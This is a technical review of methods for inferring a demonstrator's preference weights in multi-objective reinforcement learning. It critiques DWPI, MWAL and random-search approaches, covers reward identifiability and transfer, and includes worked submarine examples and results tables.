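Lu reports running the experiments on an Intel i7-1165G7, a laptop processor. On a single machine, every extra round adds to the running time. With 50 machines, random search could train 50 agents at once and finish in roughly the time of one training. MWAL couldn't do this, because each round needs the result of the previous one. The total computing would stay the same, but the ranking of the methods by elapsed time could change completely.

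The factors are therefore poor predictors for larger problems. They come from small grid worlds and would carry over only if the number of rounds and the relative effort of training the all-preference agent stayed about the same.

### When does one-time training pay for itself?

DWPI needs a lot of computation for its one-time training and almost none for each further demonstrator. FTTC, as Lu and colleagues ran it, needs a new search for each demonstrator. If the training takes A units of computation and one search takes c, DWPI uses less in total once the number of demonstrators exceeds A/c.

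We can get A/c from a speed-up factor if we know how many demonstrators the timing covered. With n demonstrators and a factor of r, the break-even point is n/r. Lu and colleagues don't give n for their timings. The natural guess is one demonstrator per treasure in Deep Sea Treasure, and one per behaviour style in the other two environments:

| Environment | Assumed n | Break-even, 2023 (random search, MWAL) | Break-even, 2024 (random search, MWAL) |
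|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | 10 | 2.3, 2.9 | 0.5, 1.2 |
| Item Gathering | 4 | 2.8, 2.8 | 0.7, 2.0 |
| Traffic | 4 | 3.4, 3.4 | 0.5, 1.3 |

On this guess, DWPI makes up the time spent on its one-time training by the fourth demonstrator at the latest. If the timings covered only one demonstrator, DWPI was faster from the start. The journal article measures accuracy in Deep Sea Treasure over the whole grid of 101 weights. If the timings covered all of those, DWPI would overtake random search only at the sixth demonstrator and MWAL only at the twelfth.

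For Deep Sea Treasure there is a second way to estimate the answer, which doesn't rely on the timings. The "one agent" in that environment is really a collection of tables, one for each weight vector on the grid, and Lu and colleagues train each table separately. So the one-time cost is about 101 ordinary trainings. If a region contains g grid points, random search needs 101/g trainings on average to find it, and the break-even point is

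101 ÷ (101/g) = g

DWPI therefore needs less training than random search after two demonstrators if all demonstrators belong to one of the narrowest regions, but only after 50 if they all want the richest treasure. With one demonstrator for each of the ten treasures, random search needs about 293 trainings, an average of 29 per demonstrator. At that rate, DWPI needs less training from the fourth demonstrator on.

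This comparison overstates DWPI's advantage because it assumes that FTTC discards its results between demonstrators. In the preprint, Lu and colleagues say that the older methods must repeat the full training for each new demonstrator. They did run the methods that way, but FTTC doesn't require it. The returns of an agent trained on given weights depend on those weights and the environment, not on the demonstrator, so an observer can store each trained agent's return vector and check new demonstrations against the stored ones before training anything. In Deep Sea Treasure, this would take at most 101 trainings for any number of demonstrators. DWPI runs the same 101 trainings at the outset, so its saving in this environment comes from keeping the results, which FTTC could also do.

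With five objectives and a step of 0.01, a complete library would need 4.6 million trainings. Storing a table for every weight vector would be equally impractical, so Lu and colleagues use a neural network in Traffic and Item Gathering. The network takes the weights as an input, so what it learns for one weight vector can help with similar ones. With such a network, training a single agent takes less computation than building a library.

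### Replacing the loop with a linear program

An observer who knows exactly how the environment works may not need repeated training. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) turns the whole search into one optimisation problem.

Instead of choosing a policy directly, their program chooses how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. These numbers are called the occupancy measure, and later visits count for less, as usual. They have two convenient properties:

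- The return on each objective is a weighted sum of the visits. If x(s, a) is the number of visits to state s with action a, and Rᵢ(s, a) is the reward for objective i, then Vᵢ is the sum of Rᵢ(s, a) · x(s, a).
- A simple balance condition separates possible visits from impossible ones. The visits to a state must equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted visits that flow in from other states.

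The program then finds the largest number B such that the apprentice beats the demonstrator by at least B on every objective. The problem is linear, so standard software can solve it. In the reported experiments, this was up to two orders of magnitude faster than MWAL.

MWAL is slow even when a computer can calculate each policy exactly. In every round, it finds a policy and measures it on k objectives. If it uses value iteration, a standard method that repeatedly updates the value of each state, the worst-case time to find a policy grows with |S|²|A|, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The time to measure the policy grows with k|S|². With 64 objectives and four actions, measuring the policy could take 16 times as long as finding it.

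Syed and colleagues wanted a policy, but the same linear program can also give a preference. Every linear program has a companion problem called its dual. Here the dual variables for the objectives are non-negative and sum to 1, so they form a weight vector. Of all possible preferences, this vector gives the demonstrator the least regret, which is the gap between the best possible utility and the demonstrator's own.

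Policy D in the submarine example, with return (-7, 9), is not the best choice under any weights. If w is the weight on treasure, the gap to policy B is 3 − 4w and the gap to policy C is 6w − 3. The larger of the two is smallest at w = 0.6, where both equal 0.6. The linear program also gives this number by mixing policies. Following B 60% of the time and C 40% of the time gives (-6.4, 9.6), which beats D by 0.6 on each objective. One calculation thus gives the weight that fits D best and a measure of how badly it fits, whereas FTTC with a tight tolerance would search for a match to D forever.

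The comparisons in Deep Sea Treasure take a lot of computation, but a linear program with only a few hundred variables could solve that problem directly. Linear programming does require the probability of every transition from every state, and it needs a variable for each pair of state and action, so a 128 by 128 grid with four moves needs 65,536 variables. Syed and colleagues put the worst-case time of a typical solver at n³·⁵ for a problem of size n, so a problem twice as large could take about 11 times as long, although solvers tend to be much faster in practice. Linear programming isn't feasible for an environment whose states are images.

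### Starting the training from somewhere better

If a linear program isn't possible, the observer can still try to shorten each training run with a warm start, which begins each round with the agent from the previous round instead of an untrained one. This can help because successive weight vectors are often similar and the agent has already learned to move around the environment. If the agent keeps separate estimates for each objective, it can also combine them under the new weights before collecting any new experience.

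An agent that starts from its previous policy can get stuck there. Suppose the submarine's first agent follows B and the next candidate weight is 0.62. Policy C is now best, but only by 3.64 to 3.44. An agent that starts from B and explores little may never find the far treasure. If the demonstrator follows C, the observer will then see a mismatch and reject a correct weight. Training a fresh agent with more exploration takes more computation, but the result doesn't depend on which weights the observer tried before.

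Another shortcut is to start training runs from states that the demonstrator visited, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy et al., 2023) does. This could help in a corridor 19 steps long, for example, where only one of four moves is right at each step and any mistake ends the run. An agent that chooses at random has one chance in 275 billion of reaching the end. If it starts one step from the end, it needs about four tries to find the last move. It can then start one step further back, and so on, for a total of about 76 tries.

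Extra practice in the demonstrator's states helps a program that only has to imitate the demonstrator, but it can bias a test of candidate weights. Suppose the demonstrator follows C and the candidate weight is 0.5, under which B is best. An agent that starts every run close to the far treasure may never discover the nearer one. It will then learn to follow C and match the demonstrator perfectly, so the observer will accept the wrong weight. To guard against this, the observer also has to train from the normal starting point, which reduces the saving.

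## Does a match with the demonstrated performance show that the preference is right?

A match shows that the candidate weights can explain the demonstrator's behaviour in the test environment. Other weights may explain it equally well, and the same weights may lead to very different behaviour elsewhere. A mismatch doesn't prove the weights wrong either, since the trained agent or the demonstrator may have made mistakes.

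### One match, many weights

If a well-trained agent follows policy B and matches the submarine's demonstrator, the match shows only that the weight lies in B's region, from 0.3 to 0.6. Watching for longer doesn't narrow this range, because every weight in it leads to the same record.

Watching the same demonstrator in another environment does help. If B isn't available there, the choice changes only at a weight of 0.45, so a demonstrator who chooses A must have a weight between 0.3 and 0.45. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, suggest combining environments for this reason. They find that most kinds of data about a single environment leave similar ambiguities.

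Some weights may hardly affect the test. Suppose the submarine has a third objective, a penalty for hitting rocks, but none of its sensible routes goes near any. The weights (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.9), for time, treasure and rocks respectively, both make B the best policy, so an agent trained on either will match the demonstrator. The two agents would behave differently only in a narrow channel, where saving time means risking the rocks.

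### Rewards that no demonstration can tell apart

This problem is worse in inverse reinforcement learning, because the observer has to infer the whole reward function. Ng and Russell described part of the ambiguity in 2000. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstration.

Preference weights have to sum to 1, so they can't all be zero. But putting all the weight on rocks has a similar effect, since every route that avoids rocks is then optimal, including the demonstrator's. Training a new agent gives some protection against accepting these weights, because the agent would probably pick a different route from the many that tie, and the observer would see a mismatch.

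Potential shaping is harder to spot. It assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s, and changes the reward for taking action a and moving from s to s′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The added terms cancel over a run, because the agent gains a state's potential on entering it and loses it on leaving. If the potential is zero wherever a run can end, only the potential of the starting state remains. Every policy's total from that state then shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999. They also showed that no other kind of added term is guaranteed to keep the best policy best if we know nothing about how the environment works, as *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) recounts.

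For example, suppose the submarine starts between two doors, and it earns a reward of −1 for each move and 10 for reaching the treasure. The left door leads to the treasure in two moves, for a total of 8. The right door takes three moves, for a total of 7. If the space behind the left door is given a potential of 5, with no discounting, the submarine earns −1 + 5 = 4 for going left at the start and −1 + 10 − 5 = 4 for the next move. The total is still 8, so the left door remains better. An agent trained on the altered reward will make the same moves as the demonstrator.

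Preference inference largely avoids shaping, because the observer can change only the weights, not the rewards themselves. The exception is an objective that is itself a shaping term. For example, if every run starts and ends at the same places, "metres of progress towards the exit" has the same total on every complete run. Its weight could be 0.1 or 0.9 without changing the best policy, as long as the other weights keep their proportions. Some methods that directly compare reward functions are designed to ignore shaping.

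Skalse and colleagues work out how uncertain the reward remains even with unlimited data of each kind. If the observer sees an optimal policy, including every action that ties for best, the reward can still be anything that makes the same actions best in each state. The best action may be better than the next by 1 point or by 1,000. If the observer sees only runs, the reward is even less certain in states that the demonstrator never visits.

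An imperfect demonstrator can reveal more about its preference than a perfect one. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, so the frequency of a mistake shows how much reward it loses. Skalse and colleagues prove that only two kinds of change to the reward leave such a policy the same, shaping and a way of redistributing reward among random outcomes.

In a simplified version, the submarine's demonstrator picks a whole route with probability proportional to e^u, where u is the route's utility. If the weight on treasure is 0.5, B is worth one point more than C, so the demonstrator picks B 2.7 times as often as C. If the weight is 0.4, B is worth two points more and the ratio is 7.4. The ratio therefore helps distinguish the two weights, whereas a perfect demonstrator would choose B every time under either. An observer who averages the runs and looks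 for a single agent that matches the average discards that ratio.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that anything computed from data is at least as ambiguous as the data. The return vector is computed from the recorded moves, so matching it can't identify the preference more precisely than the moves can.

### When the environment changes

Suppose someone blocks the left door. If the observer has learned the altered reward as a rule about states and actions, the agent still gets 4 points for trying to go left from the start. It can push against the blocked door forever, collecting 4 points each time, whereas under the true reward it would go through the right door. The problem disappears if the bonus depends on the place the agent reaches.

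Fu and colleagues tested this kind of failure with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). One neural network learns to tell the expert's moves from the agent's, while the agent learns to make moves that the network can't tell from the expert's. The observer then extracts a reward function from the network. They tried one version in which the reward could depend on the state and the action, and another in which it could depend only on the state. A separate part of the network accounted for the shaping.

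They learned rewards in one environment and trained new agents on them in another. In the first task, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze, and the experimenters moved the wall so that the old path was blocked. In the second, a simulated four-legged "ant" had to run forwards after they had shrunk and disabled two of its legs. For comparison, they also reused a policy from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which copies behaviour without recovering a reward. The benchmark site Wizwand lists the mean scores over five runs in *Transfer Learning on Point Mass-Maze shifting (test)* and *Transfer Learning on Ant Disabled Morphology (test)*:

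| What the agent used | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL reward, state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward, state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL policy, not retrained | −29.9 | −58.8 |

The state-only reward was almost as good as the true one in the maze, but less than half as good for the ant. The reward that could also depend on actions failed in both tasks. In the maze, it rewarded the point for taking its old path, which was now blocked.

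On a standard ant task, without the change, the expert scored 1,538, and AIRL scored 1,239 with the state-and-action reward and 1,089 with the state-only reward. An observer who chose the reward with the score closer to the expert's would have picked the one that later failed. This wasn't quite an FTTC test, because the agents learned alongside the reward instead of being trained from scratch afterwards. But it shows that a reward that gives a closer match in one environment can be the worse reward in another.

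Fu and colleagues prove that a reward restricted to states recovers the true reward up to a constant, but only if the true reward also depends on states alone and the environment's states are suitably connected. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, call the state-only assumption strict. In Traffic, for example, whether the agent bumps into a wall depends on which way it moves as well as where it stands. Luo and colleagues instead let the reward depend on a compressed description of state and action, trained to contain as little information as possible about how the environment works.

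The problem is worse when rewards can depend on where a move ends up. Skalse and colleagues prove that the learned reward can then have any average wherever the environment has changed, without affecting behaviour in the original environment. For example, suppose a current carries the submarine left or right with equal probability. A reward of 0 for both outcomes has the same average as a reward of +100 for left and −100 for right, so both lead to the same behaviour. If the current shifts to 90% left, the first reward still averages 0, but the second averages +80.

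Later work also suggests that AIRL's success is fragile. *bcirl learning generalizable reward functions from demonstrations* found that rewards from earlier methods overfitted the demonstrations and did not generalise to new starting points and goals, a milder change than a disabled leg. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines how the training algorithm and the environment affect whether AIRL can recover a transferable reward. Wizwand's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning on Point Maze Flipped* reports May 2026 results for transfer to a flipped maze, where AIRL scored 6 on a normalised scale and a newer method, TRIRL, scored 96. These scores alone don't show whether AIRL learned a bad reward or the new agent failed to learn from a good one.

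Weights over known objectives are much safer than a freely learned reward, because only a few numbers can be wrong. The weights can still fail, as 0.31 and 0.59 do once B is no longer available.

### When the objectives are unknown too

A weight is hard to interpret unless we know which reward it applies to. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who knows how many objectives there are but has to infer the reward for each. The observer learns from an expert's comparisons of recorded runs rather than from demonstrations. For each pair of runs, the expert answers that the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable because each is better in some respect.

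In their model, the probability of each answer depends only on the sum and standard deviation of the differences between the two runs on each objective. Suppose the first run beats the second by (3, 0, 0) on three objectives, which is an improvement with no trade-off. The sum is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.41. Differences of (-1, 2, 2) have the same sum and standard deviation, so the expert would give each answer equally often, even though the first run would now be worse on the first objective and better on the other two. An observer who inferred this trade-off would think that the second run suits someone who cares mainly about the first objective, when it is actually worse on that objective and no better on the others.

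Drago and colleagues prove that, with two objectives, the comparisons leave open only which objective is which and how strongly the two conflict. With three or more, infinitely many rotations and reflections of the objectives fit the comparisons equally well. These all preserve the sum of the objectives, so the best policy under equal weights remains best. But other weights can mean something completely different when applied to the inferred objectives. In the example, putting all the weight on the first inferred objective is the same as putting weights of (-1/3, 2/3, 2/3) on the true objectives, which penalises success on the first true objective.

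The ambiguity also affects Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. With two objectives, any policy that is best for some weighting of the inferred objectives is also best for some weighting of the true ones. With three, Drago and colleagues guarantee Pareto optimality only for weights within a distance of about 0.41 from equal weights (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Putting all the weight on one objective is 0.82 away. For weights outside the guaranteed region, another policy might be better on all three objectives, but it can't be better on every one by more than a quarter of the range of the most variable objective.

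Retraining an agent wouldn't expose this mistake, because an agent that exactly matches the demonstrator on the rotated objectives also matches on the true ones. The observer would see a perfect match and could still misread the weights.

### Rejecting the right weights

Suppose the submarine's demonstrator has a preference for which B is best, but clumsily wastes five moves on the way. The return vector is then (-9, 8) instead of (-4, 8), which is 5.0 away from B but only 4.1 away from C, at (-10, 12). An observer who looks for the closest match would choose C and conclude that the weight on treasure is above 0.6.

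MWAL, which uses the mismatch to adjust the weights, never settles. With two objectives, 50 rounds and equal starting weights, the run goes like this:

| Round | Weight on treasure | Policy learned | Agent minus demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | B | (5, 0) |
| 2 | 0.684 | C | (-1, 4) |
| 3 | 0.500 | B | (5, 0) |
| 4 | 0.684 | C | (-1, 4) |

When the agent follows B, it is five points ahead on time, so the update multiplies the ratio of the treasure weight to the time weight by 1.167⁵, or about 2.16. When it follows C, it is one point behind on time and four ahead on treasure, so the update divides the ratio by the same number. The search alternates between these two updates until the budget runs out. The 50th agent trains on 0.684, and the update after it gives 0.5. Only one of these two values is in the right region, so the observer's result depends on which one the program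 returns.

The run succeeds as apprenticeship learning. Syed and Schapire's algorithm returns an even mixture of the learned policies, which here averages (-7, 10) and beats the demonstrator by two points on each objective. But the observer would be wrong to read the weights as a description of what the demonstrator wants.

Avoiding the repeated training wouldn't solve the problem. The linear program that finds the preference with the least regret gives a weight of 0.6, exactly on the border between B and C. The problem comes from assuming that the demonstrator behaves optimally. Lu and colleagues make this objection to FTTC in their energy study, noting that even users often don't know what an optimal demonstration would be.

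The journal article by Lu and colleagues gives some evidence of the damage. They made half of the demonstrations deliberately imperfect by having a trained agent choose at random among its better actions, and averaged 100 runs for each preference. In Deep Sea Treasure, their own method, DWPI, was right every time, which they describe as 42% higher accuracy than MWAL's. MWAL was therefore right about 70% of the time, or 58% if they meant percentage points. It did well on the two richest treasures, which account for 66% of the weights tested, so it can have got very little else right. In the 2023 preprint, with perfect demonstrations, it had been right for nine of the ten treasures.

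Averaging over many runs reduces random variation but not consistent mistakes. If traffic is heavy on some runs and light on others, averaging 100 independent runs reduces the random variation to a tenth of that in a single run. But a demonstrator who wastes five moves on every run still wastes five on average.

### How much tolerance is safe?

Lu and colleagues' answer to imperfect demonstrations is to accept any match within the threshold δ, which they call policy δ-equivalence. For this to work, δ has to be at least as large as the demonstrator's error, but smaller than the distance to the nearest wrong policy. Here is how that works out for a demonstrator of type B:

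| Wasted moves | Return vector | Distance to B | Distance to C | Values of δ that accept only B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (-4, 8) | 0 | 7.2 | 0 to 7.2 |
| 3 | (-7, 8) | 3.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 to 5.0 |
| 4 | (-8, 8) | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 to 4.5 |
| 5 | (-9, 8) | 5.0 | 4.1 | none |

With five wasted moves, any δ large enough to accept B also accepts C.

The observer doesn't know in advance how clumsy the demonstrator is, so the safe choice is a δ below half the distance between the two closest policies. No return vector can then be within δ of both. B and C are 7.2 apart, so δ has to stay below 3.6, which allows for three wasted moves.

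In the full Convex Deep Sea Treasure, the treasures worth 122 and 124 have the closest return vectors. They are only 2.8 apart, so a single δ for the whole game can safely be at most 1.4, which allows for one wasted move. Yet these two treasures have the widest weight regions. The treasure worth 58 has one of the narrowest, but the nearest other return vector is 20 away, so a δ set for that treasure alone could allow for ten wasted moves.

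The best return vectors for Traffic and Item Gathering are unknown, so nobody can calculate a safe δ beforehand. The observer can estimate one from the agents trained so far, but a policy that no agent has learned yet may lie closer.

Changing the measure of distance can help when changing δ can't. If the observer counts moves in tens, the demonstrator who wastes five moves is 0.5 from B and 4.0 from C, and δ = 1 gives the right answer. The observer could also ignore moves and compare only treasure, since the treasure shows where the submarine was heading, while the move count includes its mistakes. Lu and colleagues' definition permits this because it doesn't specify the measure. But the observer has to know what kind of mistakes the demonstrator makes. Neither measure would help with a demonstrator who reaches the wrong treasure by accident.

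### Is the trained agent at fault?

A mismatch can also mean that the new agent learned badly, and results vary from run to run. The *Benchmark Summary* for imitation, an open-source software library, reports that ten runs of a simple copying method on a simulated ant averaged 2,091 points, with a standard deviation of 180, or about 9% of the mean. Suppose the scores of agents trained on the right weights are normally distributed around the demonstrator's score and vary by the same percentage. An observer who requires a match within 5% would then reject 56% of these agents.

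One check needs no further training. An agent that has found the best policy for the weights w must score at least as high under w as the demonstrator does. So the observer can compute

w · μ − w · μ_E

If the agent's utility under w is clearly lower than the demonstrator's, the training has failed, and the mismatch is not evidence against w. For example, suppose the demonstrator follows C and the candidate weight on treasure is 0.7. With that weight, an agent that gets stuck on B has a utility of 4.4, while the demonstrator has 5.4. The observer should train another agent before rejecting 0.7.

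A positive result means that the agent scored higher than the demonstrator under w. Either the weights are wrong or the demonstrator is imperfect, and the comparison can't show which. A positive result also doesn't prove that the agent learned well, because a mediocre agent can outscore a poor demonstrator.

The results of the energy study contain examples of both. Taking the published totals as the rewards on which the agents trained, the check gives:

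| Household's rule | Inferred weights (cost, comfort) | Household's totals | Agent's totals | Agent's utility minus household's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | (0.26, 0.74) | (-22.75, 18) | (-22.22, 17) | −0.60 |
| Low cost | (0.79, 0.21) | (-22.15, 0) | (-20.40, 0) | +1.38 |
| Mixture | (0.44, 0.56) | (-22.09, 12) | (-21.64, 14) | +1.32 |

In the comfort scenario, Lu and colleagues attribute the agent's lower comfort to the inferred weights, which leave some room for saving money. But under those weights the lost comfort is worth 0.74 and the saving only 0.14, so an agent that had fully learned this preference wouldn't have traded one for the other. The training is a more likely cause, since it used one day of data and the test lasted a week.

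In the other two scenarios, the households were imperfect. The mixture agent did better than its household on both cost and comfort, so the household's rule wasn't optimal for any positive weights. The low-cost household paid slightly more than the mixture household and got no comfort in return. Its inferred weight of 0.79 on cost describes the rule's aim rather than its result that week.

The comparison still distinguishes the three households. Each agent is closest to its own household, at distances of 1.1, 1.8 and 2.0, and the closest wrong pairing is 4.2 apart. A δ of 3 would therefore accept every correct pairing and reject every wrong one. But Lu and colleagues didn't set a threshold beforehand, and they tested only three weight vectors. Their results are good evidence that the first household cares more about comfort than the second does, but much weaker evidence that the first household's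 weight on comfort is 0.74 rather than, say, 0.65.

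## Can one agent trained for all preferences replace the repeated training?

An agent that takes the weight vector as an input can act on any candidate preference without further training. Step 2 of the FTTC loop then only requires changing a few numbers instead of running a complete training job. But the observer relies on this one agent for every comparison, so the inferred preferences are less accurate wherever the agent has learned badly.

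### Weights as an input

Källström and Heintz developed their agents for simulations with many interacting characters. Experts used to write the behaviour of such characters by hand, which is slow and expensive. Reinforcement learning produces the behaviour automatically, but it is usually fixed once the agent is trained. Källström and Heintz wanted users to be able to adjust it while the simulation runs.

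Their training follows the ordinary procedure, except that at the start of each episode the program picks a weight vector and gives it to the agent as part of the state. The agent's reward for that episode is the weighted sum under those weights. Over many episodes, the agent learns how the best action depends on the weights as well as on its position. A submarine trained this way would stop at the nearest treasure when given a weight of 0.2 and travel to the farthest when given 0.8.

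*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) recommends learning policies for different preferences when a user's priorities may shift over time. One of its examples is a change of government.

*Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018), describes a network that estimates a whole return vector for each action instead of a single utility. The agent multiplies each vector by the current weights and takes the action with the highest result. Old experience stays useful when the weights change, because reaching the far treasure still takes ten moves and yields 12 units.

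Abels and colleagues also keep a list of the weight vectors seen so far. They train the network on each stored experience twice, once for the current weights and once for weights from that list. They consider this necessary for the network to generalise across weights. If the weight on treasure stayed at 0.8 for a long time, a network trained only on 0.8 could lose the ability to act on 0.2.

Lu and colleagues use a simpler version, based on Källström and Heintz's agent. It stores rewards already multiplied by the weights, so each stored experience trains the network for only one weight vector.

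### From returns back to weights

The trained agent turns weights into behaviour. DWPI, Lu and colleagues' own method, learns the reverse:

1. Train one agent for all preferences.
2. Run it on many different weight vectors, and record each return vector together with the weights that produced it.
3. Train a second neural network to predict the weights from the return vector, by minimising the squared error.
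4. Average the demonstrator's return vectors and feed the result into the second network. Its output is the inferred preference.

The program itself chooses the weights in step 2, so nobody has to label any data. The second network is small (three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units in the 2023 preprint), and step 4 takes a single pass through it.

When several weights produce the same return vector, a network trained with squared error should predict their average, because that prediction has the smallest squared error. In the three-policy example, every weight from 0.3 to 0.6 produces B's return vector, (-4, 8). With evenly spaced training weights, the network should therefore output 0.45 for a demonstrator who follows B, 0.15 for one who follows A, and 0.80 for one who follows C.

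The published results fit this closely. For all ten treasures in Convex Deep Sea Treasure, DWPI's estimate from a perfect demonstration is within 0.01 of the middle of the correct range. For the richest treasure, the range runs from 0.51 to 1.00 and the estimate is 0.75. A demonstrator with a true weight of 0.95 would get the same estimate, so it depends as much on the choice of training weights as on the demonstrator.

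Averaging the weights gives a correct inference by Lu and colleagues' standard as long as they all come from the same region. Utility is linear in the weights, so a policy that is best for two weight vectors is also best for any weighted average of them, and the average stays inside the region.

This argument supports the method better than the proof in their journal article, which relies on the universal approximation theorem. That theorem guarantees that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, but not that training will find such a network. Also, many preferences can lead to the same return vector, so there is no single true function to approximate.

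### Deliberate mistakes in the training data

If the second network trained only on perfect runs, it could not reliably infer the preference of a demonstrator who makes mistakes. Lu and colleagues therefore include imperfect runs, labelled with the weights that the agent was following at the time. The network can then learn that a submarine with the return (-6, 8) probably had the same preference as one with (-4, 8).

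In the 2023 preprint, 75% of the training examples are imperfect. The program makes them by adding a penalty for unnecessary moves. The test demonstrations contain the same kind of mistake, one or two unnecessary moves.

In the 2024 article's more varied method, the agent keeps only its best few actions in each state and chooses among them at random, favouring those with higher estimated utility. Suppose the four moves have estimated utilities of 5, 4, 1 and −3, and the agent keeps the best two. With the randomness setting at 1, it picks the first move 73% of the time and the second 27%. The printed formula has a minus sign, presumably a misprint, that would make worse actions more likely. As in the tests, half the training runs are imperfect.

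An imperfect run can now end at the wrong treasure, which creates a problem for averaging. Suppose the return (-10, 1) comes equally often from agents of type A that took longer than necessary and from agents of type C that reached the nearest treasure by mistake. The average weight is 0.15 for the first group and 0.80 for the second. The prediction with the smallest squared error is their midpoint, 0.475, which falls in the region for type B even though neither group is of that type.

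### How accurate is DWPI?

The 2023 results for Convex Deep Sea Treasure are:

| Method | Perfect demonstrations | One or two extra moves |
|---|---|---|
| DWPI | 100% | 100% |
| MWAL | 90% | 80% |
| Random search | 80% | 90% |

The test has one case for each of the ten treasures, so each mistake lowers the score by ten percentage points. Random search did better with imperfect demonstrations than with perfect ones, which shows how much luck affects a test this small. MWAL's 80% may also be too high. Three of its ten published answers fall outside the correct range, so its score should be 70% unless the 0.005 listed for the treasure worth 58 is a misprint for something like 0.085.

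This task was easy for DWPI because the treasure alone identifies the weight region, and an extra move changes the time total but not the treasure. A ten-row table matching treasures to weights would also have scored 100%.

In the 2024 tests, DWPI was again right every time in Deep Sea Treasure. For the other two environments, Lu and colleagues compared the returns collected under the inferred and the true weights, using the four behaviour styles in each:

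| Environment | Measure | DWPI against random search | DWPI against MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | Accuracy | 20% higher | 42% higher |
| Traffic | Error in returns | 94.91% lower | 98.12% lower |
| Item Gathering | Error in returns | 75.24% lower | 75% lower |

Random search was therefore right 80% of the time in Deep Sea Treasure if "20% higher" means percentage points, or 83% if it means a relative increase. If the errors in the other two environments are squared, as in the article's formula, the percentages overstate the improvement. In Item Gathering, a 75% lower squared error would mean that the typical gap in returns was half as large. In Traffic, the gap would be about 4.4 times smaller than with random search and 7.3 times smaller than with MWAL.

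These improvements are large, but the baselines are weak. One is a random search, and the other is a version of MWAL that may have performed poorly because of badly scaled updates. The improvements therefore don't show that DWPI's own errors are small enough for a particular use.

The individual results in the preprint are more informative. In Traffic, DWPI inferred weights on steps of 0.03 for "fast and safe" and 0.02 for "slow and safe" from perfect demonstrations. The true weights are 0.05 and 0.01, so DWPI got the order right but inferred a ratio of about 1.5 instead of 5.

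The Item Gathering results are worse than the averages suggest. The weights on collecting red items were:

| Scenario | True weight | Inferred from perfect runs | Inferred from imperfect runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Cooperative | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Fair | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Generous | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The true weights here come from the results table. The preprint's description of the scenarios instead gives 0.19 for "fair" and 0.00 for "generous".

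DWPI recovered the competitive preference almost exactly, but the preferences it inferred for the other three scenarios are nearly identical to each other on every objective. They don't show which agent wanted the red items and which was leaving them to its neighbour. The network may have learned little more than whether the agent was cooperating. Lu and colleagues nevertheless report in the 2024 article that DWPI captured the preferences in this environment accurately, including the negative weight in the competitive scenario.

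They also tested a different input for the second network, the number of times the demonstrator visited each position. Visit counts can in principle reveal more, since two routes with the same return may pass through different places. Over five seeds, returns worked better in Deep Sea Treasure, and visit counts worked better in Traffic, though with more variation. The two were about equal in Item Gathering. Lu and colleagues suggest that in a random environment the same preference can lead to very different rewards, while the route stays more consistent.

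### Comparing returns without retraining

The weight-conditioned agent also makes it possible to score an inference without further training. In the preprint, Lu and colleagues ran the agent for 100 episodes on the inferred weights and 100 on the true weights, then compared the average utilities. In the journal article, they compared the returns.

With a real demonstrator the true weights are unknown, but the observer can still do the FTTC test without the training, by comparing the agent's returns under the inferred weights with the demonstrator's recorded returns. This also makes a grid search practical. For Traffic, a grid with a step of 0.1 has 1,001 weight vectors. Running the agent 100 times on each would take about as many episodes as five trainings of 20,000 episodes each, while retraining for every vector would take about a thousand trainings.

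The comparison assumes that the agent has learned to use its weight input. If it ignored the input, it would behave the same on the inferred and the true weights, apart from chance, so every inference would look perfect.

### When the agent is weak

Suppose the submarine's all-purpose agent never discovers the far treasure and follows B for every weight above 0.3. In DWPI's training data, B's result, (-4, 8), then appears with weights from 0.3 to 1, so the second network outputs their average, 0.65. A demonstrator with a true weight of 0.45 would follow B, and DWPI would infer a weight of 0.65. C is the best choice at that weight, so a better-trained agent acting on it would travel to the far treasure, and the demonstrator would lose 1.5 units of utility.

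Comparing returns wouldn't reveal the error, because the weak agent follows B under both 0.45 and 0.65. The error would show if the demonstrator followed C, because the agent would score lower than the demonstrator under a candidate weight such as 0.8. Scoring lower than the demonstrator is the usual sign of failed training.

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the same trained agent generated both the training data and the test demonstrations. Any bad habits it had therefore appeared in both, and the second network could learn to interpret them. A human, or an agent trained by another method, wouldn't necessarily have the same habits.

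The imperfect runs in the 2024 tests have the same limitation. The agent's random choices depend on its estimated utilities, which depend on the weights, so its mistakes can reveal how strongly it prefers one treasure to another, as Boltzmann-rational mistakes do. People may make different kinds of mistakes, such as misjudging a distance or forgetting an objective. The household energy study is a better test in this respect because the demonstrators followed fixed rules that the agent hadn't produced, but it covers only three households.

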